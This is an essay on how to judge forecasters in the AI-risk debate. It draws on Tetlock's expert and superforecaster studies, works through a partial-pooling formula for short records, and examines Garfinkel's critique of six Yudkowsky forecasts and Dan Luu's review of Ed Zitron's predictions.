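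None of these texts gives a probability, so nobody can score them. The two sides can still put better forecasts on record now. In 2024, Barnett asked Yudkowsky whether it would contradict his theory if an AI as capable as a top human at long computer tasks followed instructions as intended and let people shut it down. Soares did not expect the next models, if trained only on data up to 1990, to come up with the indirect methods that alignment researchers have since proposed for telling a superintelligence what to do. He called this forecast only a tangential test.

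Whether AI's grasp of human values makes it safer is a separate question from what anyone predicted. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that because AIs now learn concepts such as honesty very early, those concepts are more likely to shape their motives. That could be true even if MIRI never denied that AIs would grasp human values.

### How much say an author has

In November 2021, Rohin Shah was summarizing a debate between Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo for a newsletter. He sent both men a draft that described a four-step case for expecting catastrophe as Yudkowsky's "main argument". In the emails that followed, Yudkowsky asked people to stop using that phrase unless he had used it himself. He said that he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions, and that other questions would have led him to emphasize different things. He was fine with "his argument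 in the dialogue with Richard Ngo". Shah accepted this, but said that readers would still find it useful to know the main argument, if there was one.

Yudkowsky's request is reasonable. He knows better than anyone how much weight he puts on each argument, and a critic who decides which one is central can pick whichever has aged worst. Even a careful reader can misreport him. Shah's draft said Yudkowsky had called one of Ngo's proposals "plausible", and Yudkowsky objected that it was not. Shah had taken the word from the phrase "among the more plausible advance-specified miracles" in the debate.

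On the other hand, authors have a stake in how people read their old work, and once they know the outcome they may sincerely misremember what they expected. If an author could veto every reading, nobody could show that the author had been wrong. Barnett made a related point when he told Yudkowsky that he was responding to what Yudkowsky had written because he could not know what Yudkowsky had thought. Bensinger seems to have seen the problem too, since he wrote that readers who suspected his colleagues of revising history would find old quotations more convincing than new denials.

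It seems best to let authors describe their present views and rank their own arguments, but to rely on evidence from the time for what they originally claimed. A later explanation should count for more when it fits the original text. Yudkowsky's explanation of his 2007 essay fits fairly well. In a note added in May 2024, he says he would have used an AI as the example if he had been writing about what AIs can't do, and he does stress in the essay that the Outcome Pump is not sentient. But he also wrote in it that the only safe genie is one that shares all its user's standards of judgment, so readers did not invent the connection with intelligent machines. He accepts that the essay supports a larger argument about AI.

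### A record form

A critic can enter the results of all these steps on a short form. This one is for a sentence from Yudkowsky's essay.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact words | "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." |
| Source and date | *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, 2007; the current page has a note from May 2024 |
| Speaker and capacity | Eliezer Yudkowsky, in his own essay |
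| Kind of statement | A general claim, supported by an illustration |
| Event and deadline | None |
| Probability | None |
| Later retraction or explanation | No retraction; in 2024 he said the essay was about what an AI's preferences must contain, and not about what an AI could understand |
| Endorsement by others | Bensinger wrote a follow-up in 2013; neither side cites an endorsement from 2007 |
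| Can a critic score it? | No, because it names no event that could happen or fail to happen by a date |

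## How much a person's past accuracy shows

A person's forecasting record reflects both skill and luck, but only skill is a reason to trust their next forecast. Much of the evidence on how to separate the two comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He scored the forecasts of political experts for about two decades and found that, on the whole, they forecast poorly. He then helped run a tournament in which some volunteers forecast well and continued to do so.

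### Experts against simple rules

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts in politics, universities, business and journalism. He asked them about subjects inside and outside their fields, according to *The Guessing Game*, a WNYC Studios radio segment on the book. Some questions were about events as far as five years ahead. According to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), the questions starting from 1988 included whether apartheid would end without violence, whether a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev and whether the United States would go to war in the Persian Gulf. The Long Now Foundation (2007) put the total at 28,000 forecasts, while WNYC Studios put it at more than 82,000, about three times as many. WNYC Studios may have counted the probability of each possible answer separately.

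Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

Tetlock also compared the experts with rules that need no expertise. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that the experts lost to simple rules predicting that the recent past would continue, and lost by a wide margin to more sophisticated statistical models. Mellers and colleagues, who include Tetlock, write that the experts often struggled to beat simple models or even chance. For AI, a comparable rule might be that last year's trend in a test score will continue for another year. Someone who forecasts a plateau or a sudden leap deserves credit for insight only if such forecasts beat that rule over many questions.

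Knowing a subject well raised the experts' confidence more than their accuracy. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said his major finding was that political experts are "pretty seriously overconfident". According to the Long Now Foundation, most of his comparisons between kinds of expert found no difference in accuracy, and Collins writes that accuracy differed only by thinking style. Knowing whether an expert was a professor or a journalist, or a conservative or a liberal, would therefore have helped little in guessing their accuracy.

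### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock took the names of the two thinking styles from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and use it to explain as much as they can, while foxes know many small things, distrust grand theories and combine information that may conflict. Foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination.

One reason was that foxes changed their minds more. Tetlock used the odds each expert had stated beforehand to calculate how much the expert's confidence should have changed after a surprising outcome. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that foxes made about 59% of the prescribed change and hedgehogs 19%, and that in some exercises hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction. If an outcome should have lowered someone's confidence in a theory from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would have ended up at about 62% and a typical hedgehog at about 74%.

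People who sound like hedgehogs are easy to find in the AI dispute. One derives every forecast from the danger of a superintelligence with the wrong goals, another from the limits of programs that predict text. A critic should be careful about marking either of them down for it, because the later evidence that hedgehogs forecast less accurately is weaker. In Tetlock's forecasting tournament, participants rated themselves on a five-point scale from fox to hedgehog, and Mellers and colleagues found no significant relation between these ratings and accuracy. Scores on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking did predict accuracy, but the correlation was only 0.10 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

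The two results may not conflict. People are poor judges of their own thinking, one question is a crude measure, and the volunteers were unusually open-minded, so there was less variation to detect. Even so, if a forecaster has scores, those scores are much better evidence than her thinking style.

### Finding superforecasters

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a tournament in which five university groups competed to forecast world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers belonged to the winning group, the Good Judgment Project. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years.

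The group recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. Each had at least a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of tests. A total of 2,246 began the first year. Over the two years they could forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. IARPA chose the questions and defined their terms. For example, a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in China meant at least 20 infections and five deaths.

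Volunteers chose which questions to answer and could revise their forecasts until a question closed. Because people could have improved their averages by picking easy questions, the researchers compared each person's score on a question with other people's scores on the same question.

After the first year, the researchers took the five best forecasters from each of the 12 experimental groups, called these 60 people superforecasters, and put them into five elite teams of 12. Of the other volunteers who gave probabilities in the second year, some worked alone and some in ordinary teams, and about half of each kind received training. The table gives second-year scores on Brier's original 0-to-2 scale for questions that stayed open at least a month.

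| | Forecasts from the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last week. The table also shows how much easier forecasting becomes as the deadline approaches. If one AI commentator forecast an event three years ahead and another forecast it a month ahead, the difference in their scores would mostly reflect how far ahead each forecast was made.

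The training took about 45 minutes. It taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates where they could, and to watch for errors such as overconfidence. Team members shared news articles and criticized one another's reasoning. In the 2015 analysis, Mellers and colleagues found a correlation with accuracy of 0.17 for training and 0.30 for teamwork, compared with 0.22 each for intelligence and political knowledge. The researchers assigned people to training and teams at random, so the correlations for training and teamwork are unlikely to exist merely because better forecasters chose to train or join teams.

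A forecaster's score depends partly on the people around her. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues attribute the Good Judgment Project's success to finding talent, training people, putting them in teams, grouping the best in elite teams, and combining forecasts with new algorithms. Only the first of these involves choosing able individuals. If a superforecaster later forecasts AI developments on her own, her tournament score may overstate how well she will do.

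### How far accuracy lasted

If the best scores had been luck, the people who earned them should have fallen back to average on later questions. Mellers and colleagues tested this with 743 people who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. After the first 25 questions closed, when people had attempted about 15 on average, the researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. The gap between these groups persisted over the remaining questions for two years and averaged 0.54 standard deviations, adjusted for the difficulty of each question.

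AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that people's accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with their accuracy in the next, and that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year.

A correlation of 0.65 implies substantial regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Someone two standard deviations better than average one year would typically be about 1.3 better the next, because people at the top of a ranking have usually been lucky as well as good. But Mellers and colleagues (2014) found no evidence that superforecasters as a group regressed in the second year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they avoided regression two years in a row.

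The lack of regression to the mean is impressive, but it does not prove that the first-year scores were free of luck. The superforecasters joined elite teams just when their scores should have slipped. They also worked much harder, averaging 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. These changes may have offset a decline in their scores, but the researchers moved all 60 top performers into elite teams, which left no similar group working as before for comparison. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* concludes that superforecasters are partly discovered and partly created.

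Even good forecasters did badly on some questions. One tournament question, posed in September 2011, was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, which was how often this had happened in earlier four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. On a scale where 2 is the worst possible score, trained teams averaged 1.44 and untrained people working alone averaged 1.31. Judging the two groups by this question alone would have ranked them in the wrong order.

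The volunteers were fairly well calibrated, but they were overconfident when they called an outcome 100% certain. Those forecasts were right only about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time when made in the last fifth.

### How long a record has to be

In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) studied how soon a person's record becomes more useful than what researchers can learn about the person beforehand. They used two seasons of a later IARPA tournament. In 2018, 326 volunteers forecast 188 questions, and in 2019, 547 paid workers forecast 398.

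Himmelstein and colleagues divided each season's questions into an earlier and a later half, and compared people's accuracy on the two. The correlation was between 0.36 and 0.40 in the first season and between 0.54 and 0.66 in the second, depending on how they measured accuracy. The simplest measure averaged each person's scores after adjusting for the difficulty of each question. The others also adjusted for how long before the deadline each forecast came, and they usually predicted later accuracy better.

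They then predicted each person's accuracy on later questions from tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge, and from the person's record so far, including how many forecasts the person had made. By the time 20 questions had resolved, the record predicted accuracy better than the tests did.

That is partly because the tests predicted skill poorly. Together with age, gender and education, they accounted for only 14% of the differences in skill between people in the first season and 11% in the second. Among the volunteers, the number of forecasts in a person's record predicted later accuracy better than past accuracy did until about 40 questions had resolved, partly because some people kept revising their answers. The paid workers differed less in effort, and for them past accuracy was the best predictor from the start.

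Estimates of skill kept improving as people answered more questions. After 80 questions in the first season, the best model, which used both the record and the tests, accounted for 57% of the differences in skill between people on the remaining questions. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, also call past accuracy the best predictor of future accuracy. But Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) warn that sufficiently reliable scores may require 100 or more questions that resolve soon, and that organizers may lack the time or money for that many. Hardly any public commentators on AI have made 100 forecasts that can be scored.

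### From a hundred days to several decades

The average question in the Good Judgment Project stayed open for 102 days in the first two years, and for 68 and 87 days in the two later seasons. The questions were clear, and forecasters saw new scores whenever one closed, so they could learn from their mistakes within weeks. Someone who forecasts in 2026 that AI will or won't cause a catastrophe by 2060 may wait 34 years for a single result.

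Tetlock's older study has the longest horizons of the three, at up to five years, and its experts did worst. That fits the idea that forecasting skill declines as the horizon lengthens, but the studies also differed in their participants and questions, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference was due to the horizon.

Some of what superforecasters did well would be hard to repeat on such a question. They began with how often similar events had happened, as they did with the China Sea, but nobody can count the earlier cases in which a society built AI more capable than people. They also revised their forecasts repeatedly as news came in. This improves a score averaged over the time a question is open, but it doesn't help a government that has to decide this year. Other habits, such as looking for contrary evidence and avoiding extreme confidence, would plausibly help however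 far off the event is, though nobody has yet measured how much.

The tournaments therefore support only some uses of a record. If a person has beaten other forecasters on a hundred clear questions about what AI will do within a year, her forecasts deserve more weight than theirs on next year's questions. Himmelstein and colleagues do not settle how well their results from geopolitics apply to other subjects, though they suspect that a record would be even more informative where forecasters know the subject well.

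A forecaster's record on short-term questions is much weaker support for her probability of extinction by 2100 than for another short-term forecast. Superforecasters earned their earlier scores on questions that mostly closed within months, yet people sometimes cite their low estimates of AI risk, including those from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, as if those scores had tested them on such long-range questions. Likewise, a run of bad forecasts about next year's AI systems removes one possible reason to trust someone's estimate for 2100, but it does not show that the estimate is bad. Readers then have to judge the estimate by the arguments for it.

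### Weighing a short record

A critic who has only a few scored forecasts by one person can estimate that person's skill by partial pooling, which means taking a weighted average of the person's own record and their group's. This uses the information in the person's record without giving luck too much influence.

To find the right weight, let m be the group's mean Brier score and x the person's mean over n questions. A person's "true skill" here is the average score they would get over a very large number of similar questions. Let t be the standard deviation of true skill between people, and s the standard deviation of one person's scores from question to question. If the questions are independent, the error that luck adds to x has a variance of s²/n, which shrinks as n grows.

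The critic's estimate is m + w(x − m), where w is the weight on the person's own record. If w is too small, the critic misses real differences between people, and the expected squared error from this is (1 − w)²t². If w is too large, the critic mistakes luck for skill, which adds w²s²/n. The sum of the two is smallest when

w = t² / (t² + s²/n)

The weight is therefore the share of the variation in people's records that comes from skill. It is higher when there are more questions, when people differ more in skill, and when each person's scores vary less.

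In an invented example, a group's mean Brier score is 0.20 on the modern scale, and one member's mean is 0.30, which is worse. The spread of skill, t, is 0.05, and the spread of one person's scores, s, is 0.20.

| Questions | Weight on own record | Estimated skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.206 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.224 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.286 |

For five questions, t² is 0.0025 and s²/n is 0.04/5 = 0.008, so the weight is 0.0025/0.0105, or about 0.24. The person's record is 0.10 worse than the group's, but the critic should expect their future scores to be only about 0.024 worse. If the person had the same average over a hundred questions, the critic should expect their future scores to be about 0.086 worse.

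Five questions also leave the critic very unsure. If skill and luck both follow a bell curve, this person still has about a 29% chance of being truly better than the group's average. After a hundred questions, that chance is practically zero. The rule also applies to successes. Someone whose five forecasts averaged an excellent 0.05 would get an estimate of 0.164, which is better than average but far less impressive than the record.

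The spreads in the example are invented, but data from real tournaments suggest they are roughly realistic. Mellers and colleagues' 2015 paper reports a Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency, of 0.88 for people who had attempted an average of 121 questions. Alpha estimates the same share as w, so this figure implies that s² is about 16.5 times t², compared with 16 times in the example, and that five questions would get a weight of about 0.23. The calculation is rough because people answered different questions, and because training and teamwork widened the differences between them.

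Data from the later tournament can be used to check the formula. When the same people answer two sets of questions, only their skill is common to both scores, so the correlation between the scores should also equal w. The paid workers answered about 55 questions each, or about 27 in each half of the season. With the ratio of 16.5, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.62, within the range that Himmelstein and colleagues found. The first season's volunteers answered only about 14 questions each, or about 7 per half, for which the formula gives 0.30, somewhat below the actual figures.

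### Five famous predictions

Many people in the AI dispute are known for about five predictions or fewer. Even if a critic could score all five, the formula would give that record a weight of only about a quarter. That weight assumes the five are a fair sample of what the person forecast, which famous predictions seldom are. People repeat predictions that turned out spectacularly wrong or spectacularly right, and the latter can include lucky guesses from a large crowd. The formula corrects for luck but not for the way these predictions were selected.

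It also assumes that each question is a separate test. Suppose a skeptic made five predictions that all followed from a belief that larger language models would soon stop improving. If that belief is wrong, most of the predictions will fail. If the luck in any two of them has a correlation of 0.5, the five count as fewer than two independent questions, so the weight falls to about 0.09 and the estimate to 0.209. The same applies to a pessimist whose five predictions all depended on one date for human-level AI.

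A short record should count for more if public commentators differ in skill far more than tournament volunteers do, for instance because some commentators are very poor forecasters. If t is 0.10 instead of 0.05, five independent questions get a weight of 0.56 and the estimate becomes 0.256. But using the larger value would require evidence that commentators' skill varies that much. A few notorious failures are not enough, because unusual failures are the ones that become notorious.

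Skill on short-range questions may carry over only partly to long-range forecasts. If people's skill varies as much at long range as at short range, the critic should multiply the weight by the correlation between the two kinds of skill. Nobody knows this correlation, but if it were 0.3, another invented figure, even a hundred short-range questions would get a weight of only 0.86 × 0.3 = 0.26 in judging a forecast for 2060.

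Partial pooling uses other people's scores to estimate a person's accuracy, but it doesn't attribute their forecasts to her. The group's scores are a starting point when the critic knows little about her, and they matter less with each of her own forecasts that resolves. Some readers will object that this judges her by other people's mistakes, and the objection is stronger when a critic chooses the group to suit the conclusion. In the example, a group mean of 0.25 instead of 0.20 would have raised the estimate after five questions from 0.224 to 0.262, a larger change than the person's five predictions made.

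A suitable group is people who answered similar questions at a similar distance from the deadline, whatever they think about AI risk. For Hall, the economist who forecast the end of translation agencies, the group might be other economists who gave probabilities for AI's effects on employment. Using "doomers" or "skeptics" as the group would require a mean score for each camp on comparable questions. If no such score is available, the critic should state which group mean she assumed and calculate the estimate using more than one mean.

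## Scoring one named forecaster

Scoring one person's forecasts takes only simple arithmetic once someone has listed them. Making the list is harder, because a critic who already knows the outcomes can produce almost any result by choosing which forecasts to include. Critics have tried to score the forecasts of Yudkowsky and of Ed Zitron, a writer who thinks the AI industry is a sham.

### Choosing the forecasts before checking the outcomes

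Quoting only the misses or only the hits of Hall, the economist from the translators example, misrepresents her record even if every quotation is accurate.

To prevent this, the critic should decide on the period, the sources and what qualifies as a forecast before looking up any results. For Hall, the rule might cover every statement on her blog from 2021 to 2025 that names an event and a deadline. The critic then collects every statement that meets the rule, scores them all and publishes the list. If there are too many to check, the critic can draw some at random. The summary should give the hits, the misses and the total, along with the number of statements that were too vague to score or have not yet resolved.

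Critics usually start scoring a forecaster because they have already noticed some bad forecasts, and a rule written afterwards for selecting which forecasts to count can't remove that bias. It helps to use a source that anyone else would have chosen, such as every issue of the forecaster's newsletter.

It also helps if somebody else does the scoring. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* (2026), the software engineer Dan Luu wrote that admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy on a set of predictions. Luu checked the same predictions and got 7%. A gap that large must come mostly from how generously each scorer read the predictions.

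The critic should count forecasts that the forecaster has since disowned, because otherwise anyone could get a perfect record by disowning every miss. The critic should also report early and late forecasts separately, so that readers can see whether the forecaster improved. A critic who leaves out Hall's misses from before she was 25 must also leave out her hits from those years.

A forecast repeated with the same deadline counts as one forecast. If the person moves the deadline, it counts as a new one. Someone who predicts a market crash every year for ten years, and is right only in the tenth, has one hit and nine misses.

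Luu points out that a forecaster could be right every time even though all their reasoning was mistaken, and that another could have a terrible record despite sensible reasons. It is safer to score the event as stated and discuss the reasons separately, since a critic who mixes them will be tempted to excuse allies' misses and discount opponents' hits. Suppose half the translation agencies closed, as Hall had forecast, but because the government stopped paying for translators and not because software replaced them, as she had expected. She would get credit for the hit, but readers would learn little about her grasp of AI. If she had also forecast what share of translation software would do, the critic could have scored her reason as well.

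### Six examples from Yudkowsky's career

Ben Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* in June 2022, after Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was almost certain to die and could only hope to "die with dignity". Garfinkel gave six examples of Yudkowsky’s views that he considered dramatic and overconfident, and called the first two fairly clear-cut.

In an essay he last revised in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology able to build things atom by atom would arrive "no later than 2010". He also wrote of "the virtual certainty of deliberate misuse" of a technology that could destroy the planet. The date was wrong, but nobody can score his expectation of what nanotechnology would do, because it was conditional on the technology arriving. Garfinkel reads the essay as predicting extinction by default. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, commenting on Garfinkel's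 post, said that the essay might only mean that some misuse was certain. He added that Yudkowsky had written most of it at 17.

The other clear-cut example is Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast that his small team would build a transhuman AI. He gave a range of 2005 to 2020, so the forecast has failed even at its latest date. Two defenders pointed out that he had hedged it, though one of them, Bensinger, still thought it sounded overconfident.

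Garfinkel calls the next three examples somewhat disputable. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team with little computing power would use a few deep insights to write an AI that could reprogram itself, and the AI would then improve explosively. Garfinkel thinks this forecast will probably fail, because AI progress since then has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data.

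Garfinkel also reports that Yudkowsky, when Hanson pressed him, suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. But in the reply, which Garfinkel quotes in a footnote, Yudkowsky began, "Twenty orders of magnitude in a week doesn't sound right", and made an exception for the last stage, after the AI has nanotechnology. Garfinkel fairly says that the prediction would be extreme even at ten orders of magnitude, but a critic should score what Yudkowsky said.

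People who know the debate well disagree about whose predictions have been more accurate. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks Yudkowsky was approximately correct. The writer Gwern Branwen argues that today's AI, in which short general-purpose programs learn to do many different tasks, resembles Yudkowsky's picture more than Hanson's, which had many specialized systems. Paul Christiano thinks the world has looked more like Hanson's predictions of gradual, widespread progress, but that Hanson's dates for AI look bad.

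Yudkowsky is hard to score partly because he made several forecasts at once. His forecast about computing power looks poor, and even Bensinger thinks Yudkowsky underestimated how much AGI was likely to need. But no AI has yet gone through the kind of takeoff they were arguing about, so nobody can say whether it will be sudden or whether one team will lead it.

The remaining disputable examples are about Yudkowsky's arguments. A critic can reasonably hold weak arguments against him, but cannot count them as failed forecasts. Garfinkel thinks that Yudkowsky's case for AI risk in the early 2010s had too many gaps, particularly its reliance on a sudden takeoff, to support the roughly 50% chance of doom that Yudkowsky recalls giving at the time. Garfinkel also thinks that Yudkowsky put too much weight on "coherence arguments". These start from a theorem that anyone whose preferences are consistent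 in certain ways acts as if maximizing some quantity, and they conclude that advanced AI will pursue goals single-mindedly. Rohin Shah, whose criticism Garfinkel cites, said in the comments that he rejects only one way of getting from the theorem to a catastrophe, and that there are others.

The last example is that Yudkowsky had not publicly acknowledged this mixed record. Habryka replied that Yudkowsky had repeatedly disowned his early views but still believed the disputed ones, so he could not honestly say he had been wrong about them. Bensinger mentioned Yudkowsky's 20,000-word series about his mistakes. Garfinkel had seen such writing, but thought it explained why Yudkowsky took so long to worry about AI. He could not find a passage where Yudkowsky said what his errors about nanotechnology and AI dates had taught him about forecasting. His complaint is reasonable, because disowning a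 forecast doesn't show that the person now makes better ones.

So only two of the six forecasts have clearly resolved. Both were wrong, and neither gave a probability. Under partial pooling, with the spreads used earlier, two forecasts would get a weight of only about a ninth even if they had been picked at random.

One commenter proposed adding Yudkowsky's extreme confidence in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics to the list. Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident about it, but said it didn't feel like a matter of track record because nothing had happened since to test the claim.

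### How far the cherry-picked list goes

Garfinkel labeled his examples "cherry-picked" in their heading and wrote that a fuller survey "would surely give a more positive impression". In a footnote, he said that cherry-picking is normally bad even when the writer admits it. He thought it was fair here because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successful predictions.

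That defense is adequate for a limited purpose. If people say someone has an exceptionally good record, a few serious misses they hadn't heard about are relevant, even without a full list. But Garfinkel's conclusion also compared Yudkowsky with other people who have thought about AI risk, and to support that he would have had to look at their forecasts too. Habryka said he could write a more damaging post of this kind about any other central figure in effective altruism, the movement most of Garfinkel's readers belonged to.

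In a later comment on what he would change, Garfinkel agreed that readers could fairly regard his main claim as "importantly under-supported". He said he should either have defended it properly or presented the post as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He would also have qualified or dropped the example about coherence arguments, and stated his claim about takeoff more carefully.

He also explained where the examples came from. Some years earlier, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the field's history, and had come away with the impression that a dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky at every stage of his career. When he decided to write about this, he used the examples that immediately came to mind. He then realized they could easily be a biased sample, but he didn't want to do "a thorough accounting exercise", so he labeled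 them as cherry-picked. He said that not describing this process in the post was a significant oversight.

Garfinkel still thinks that Yudkowsky's record suggests a bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions. Habryka objected to the phrase about every stage of Yudkowsky's career because both clear examples come from its very beginning. Garfinkel defends using old forecasts because those are the ones that have had time to resolve. He also sees a close parallel between Yudkowsky's early expectation that nanotechnology would soon kill everyone and his current expectation that AI soon will. That parallel is a good reason to include the nanotechnology forecast, but the forecast is one data point, made when Yudkowsky was 20 at most.

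The post limits its conclusion to Yudkowsky "specifically", and an exchange in the comments shows why that matters. One reader pointed out that Nate Soares, who was then running MIRI, held very similar views and gave a similar probability of doom, so a critic of Yudkowsky's record should also discuss Soares's. Another replied that Soares's agreement was weak evidence, because MIRI would hardly have chosen a director who disagreed. That may be right, but it concerns how independent the two men's opinions are, and doesn't make Yudkowsky's forecasts from 1999 part of Soares's record.

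### Whether a pioneer's overconfidence matters

Richard Ngo thought that too many people relied heavily on Yudkowsky's views, but he still voted against the post. He replied that breaking ground in a new field is very different from forecasting the weather, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that if a critic couldn't write a similar post about another researcher, it was almost always because that researcher had never made any big claims. He also argued that for large questions about the future, deferring to someone is mainly a way of finding out which ideas to take seriously, and that the exact probabilities matter much less.

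Garfinkel answered that an unusually original thinker's probabilities do not necessarily deserve unusual weight. He thought his readers already took AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%. Later he compared pioneers to the first person to take the covid lab-leak theory seriously, who is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and some are early because they are too easily convinced.

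Shah called Ngo's position "overly research-centric". Researchers need ideas, but a funder dividing money between AI and biosecurity needs probabilities. If the chance that AI kills everyone is 99.99%, preventing extinction by a pandemic makes a difference in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, it makes a difference in more than half of cases. Shah had heard only second-hand that Yudkowsky's figure was 99.99%, and Ngo guessed that it was really around 95%. Even at 95%, preventing extinction by a pandemic would make a difference in only one case in 20.

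Ngo replied with a calculation about an organization that would help Yudkowsky with his research. He assumed that its value depends mainly on whether a few of Yudkowsky's key claims are right, and that Yudkowsky gives them 90% while Ngo gives them 10%. A funder who trusts only Yudkowsky would value the organization nine times as highly as one who trusts only Ngo. But a sensible funder would correct for overconfidence. If she assumes that Yudkowsky is twice as confident as he should be, his 90% becomes 45%. She might then give this corrected opinion 30% of her trust and the rest to researchers who agree with Ngo:

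0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

If she gave Yudkowsky no special weight, she would use 0.1. The choice of whether to give him special weight, which was the subject of Garfinkel's post, therefore changes the organization's value by a factor of about two. Ngo considered this small given everything else a funder doesn't know.

Shah thought this a "crazy way" to judge cost-effectiveness. By the same method, if one person gives the case for deworming children a 70% chance of being right and another gives it 50%, their estimates of its value can never differ by more than a factor of 1.4. But they may also disagree about how much good it does, possibly by a factor of a thousand. Ngo then restated his view, saying that people should divide their resources among a few coherent views of the world and let each view guide its own share, rather than average probabilities. Shah agreed that this was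 reasonable, but pointed out that lowering someone's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 would still move a fifth of the resources.

Shah has the stronger argument about decisions. Ngo is right that Yudkowsky's original ideas are a reason to read him, and a forecasting record can't measure them. But they aren't a reason to adopt his probabilities, which were the subject of the post.

Ngo's remark about people who never make big claims also applies to scoring. Someone who makes no forecasts has no misses, so counting only misses favors people who don't forecast. Comparing people on the same question, as the tournaments did, avoids this problem. In 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that the most realistic estimate for AI "transcendence" was 2020, and one commenter on Garfinkel's post listed this among his failures. Another guessed that it implied about a 15% chance for the years 2025 to 2030, and that even the more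 thoughtful people at the time would have said 1%. If such AI arrives in those years, the 15% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.72 and the 1% forecast 0.98, where lower is better. If it doesn't, they will get 0.02 and 0.0001. Yudkowsky missed his central date, but nobody can yet say whether he did better or worse than his contemporaries on this question.

Gwern wanted to give Yudkowsky credit because far more people share his concern about AI now than in the 1990s. Garfinkel replied with an imaginary forecaster who says in 2020 that there is a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invades Ukraine, most people raise their estimates, but these remain much closer to 0% than to 50%. The forecaster was right about the direction, and people should probably have listened to him sooner, but 50% may still have been far too high.

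### Luu's review of Ed Zitron

Ed Zitron writes a newsletter about the AI industry that, according to Longreads (2025), readers often forward to one another. Longreads calls him an "unrepentant technopessimist" and says he also works as a publicist, mostly for technology companies, including some in AI. Luu chose him because he was the most widely cited AI skeptic Luu had seen.

Luu begins by disclosing his possible biases. He says he has never been strongly for or against the idea of rapid AI progress. In 2015 he wrote that people underestimated AI's ability to replace workers, and in 2022 he found that well-known futurists had mostly been wrong. He doesn't work for an AI lab or a company that supplies one, and he owns shares in AI companies mainly through index funds. He once interviewed at an AI lab and failed the phone screen. These disclosures are helpful, but they omit his exasperation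 with Zitron, whose claims he repeatedly calls nonsense. He could still be scoring Zitron accurately, but a second scorer would help here too.

Luu works through a November 2024 talk, which he says he picked arbitrarily, to show how Zitron reasons. In it, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the large technology companies no longer knew how to grow, so they were forcing AI into everything out of desperation. Luu compares these claims with the companies' results.

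| | Revenue in 2023 | Revenue in 2025 | Revenue growth, first half of 2026 | Operating profit growth, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $135 billion | $201 billion | 30% | 10% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $307 billion | $403 billion | 23% | 30% |
| Microsoft | $228 billion | $305 billion | 18% | 19% |

Luu also examined Zitron's evidence. Zitron seems to have based his claim that Meta is declining on an outside firm's estimates of Facebook's audience, which Luu considers unreliable, and Meta's own figures show no lasting fall. Zitron blamed one Google executive for damaging the search engine. Luu replied that even if this were true, Google could still grow through YouTube and its cloud business.

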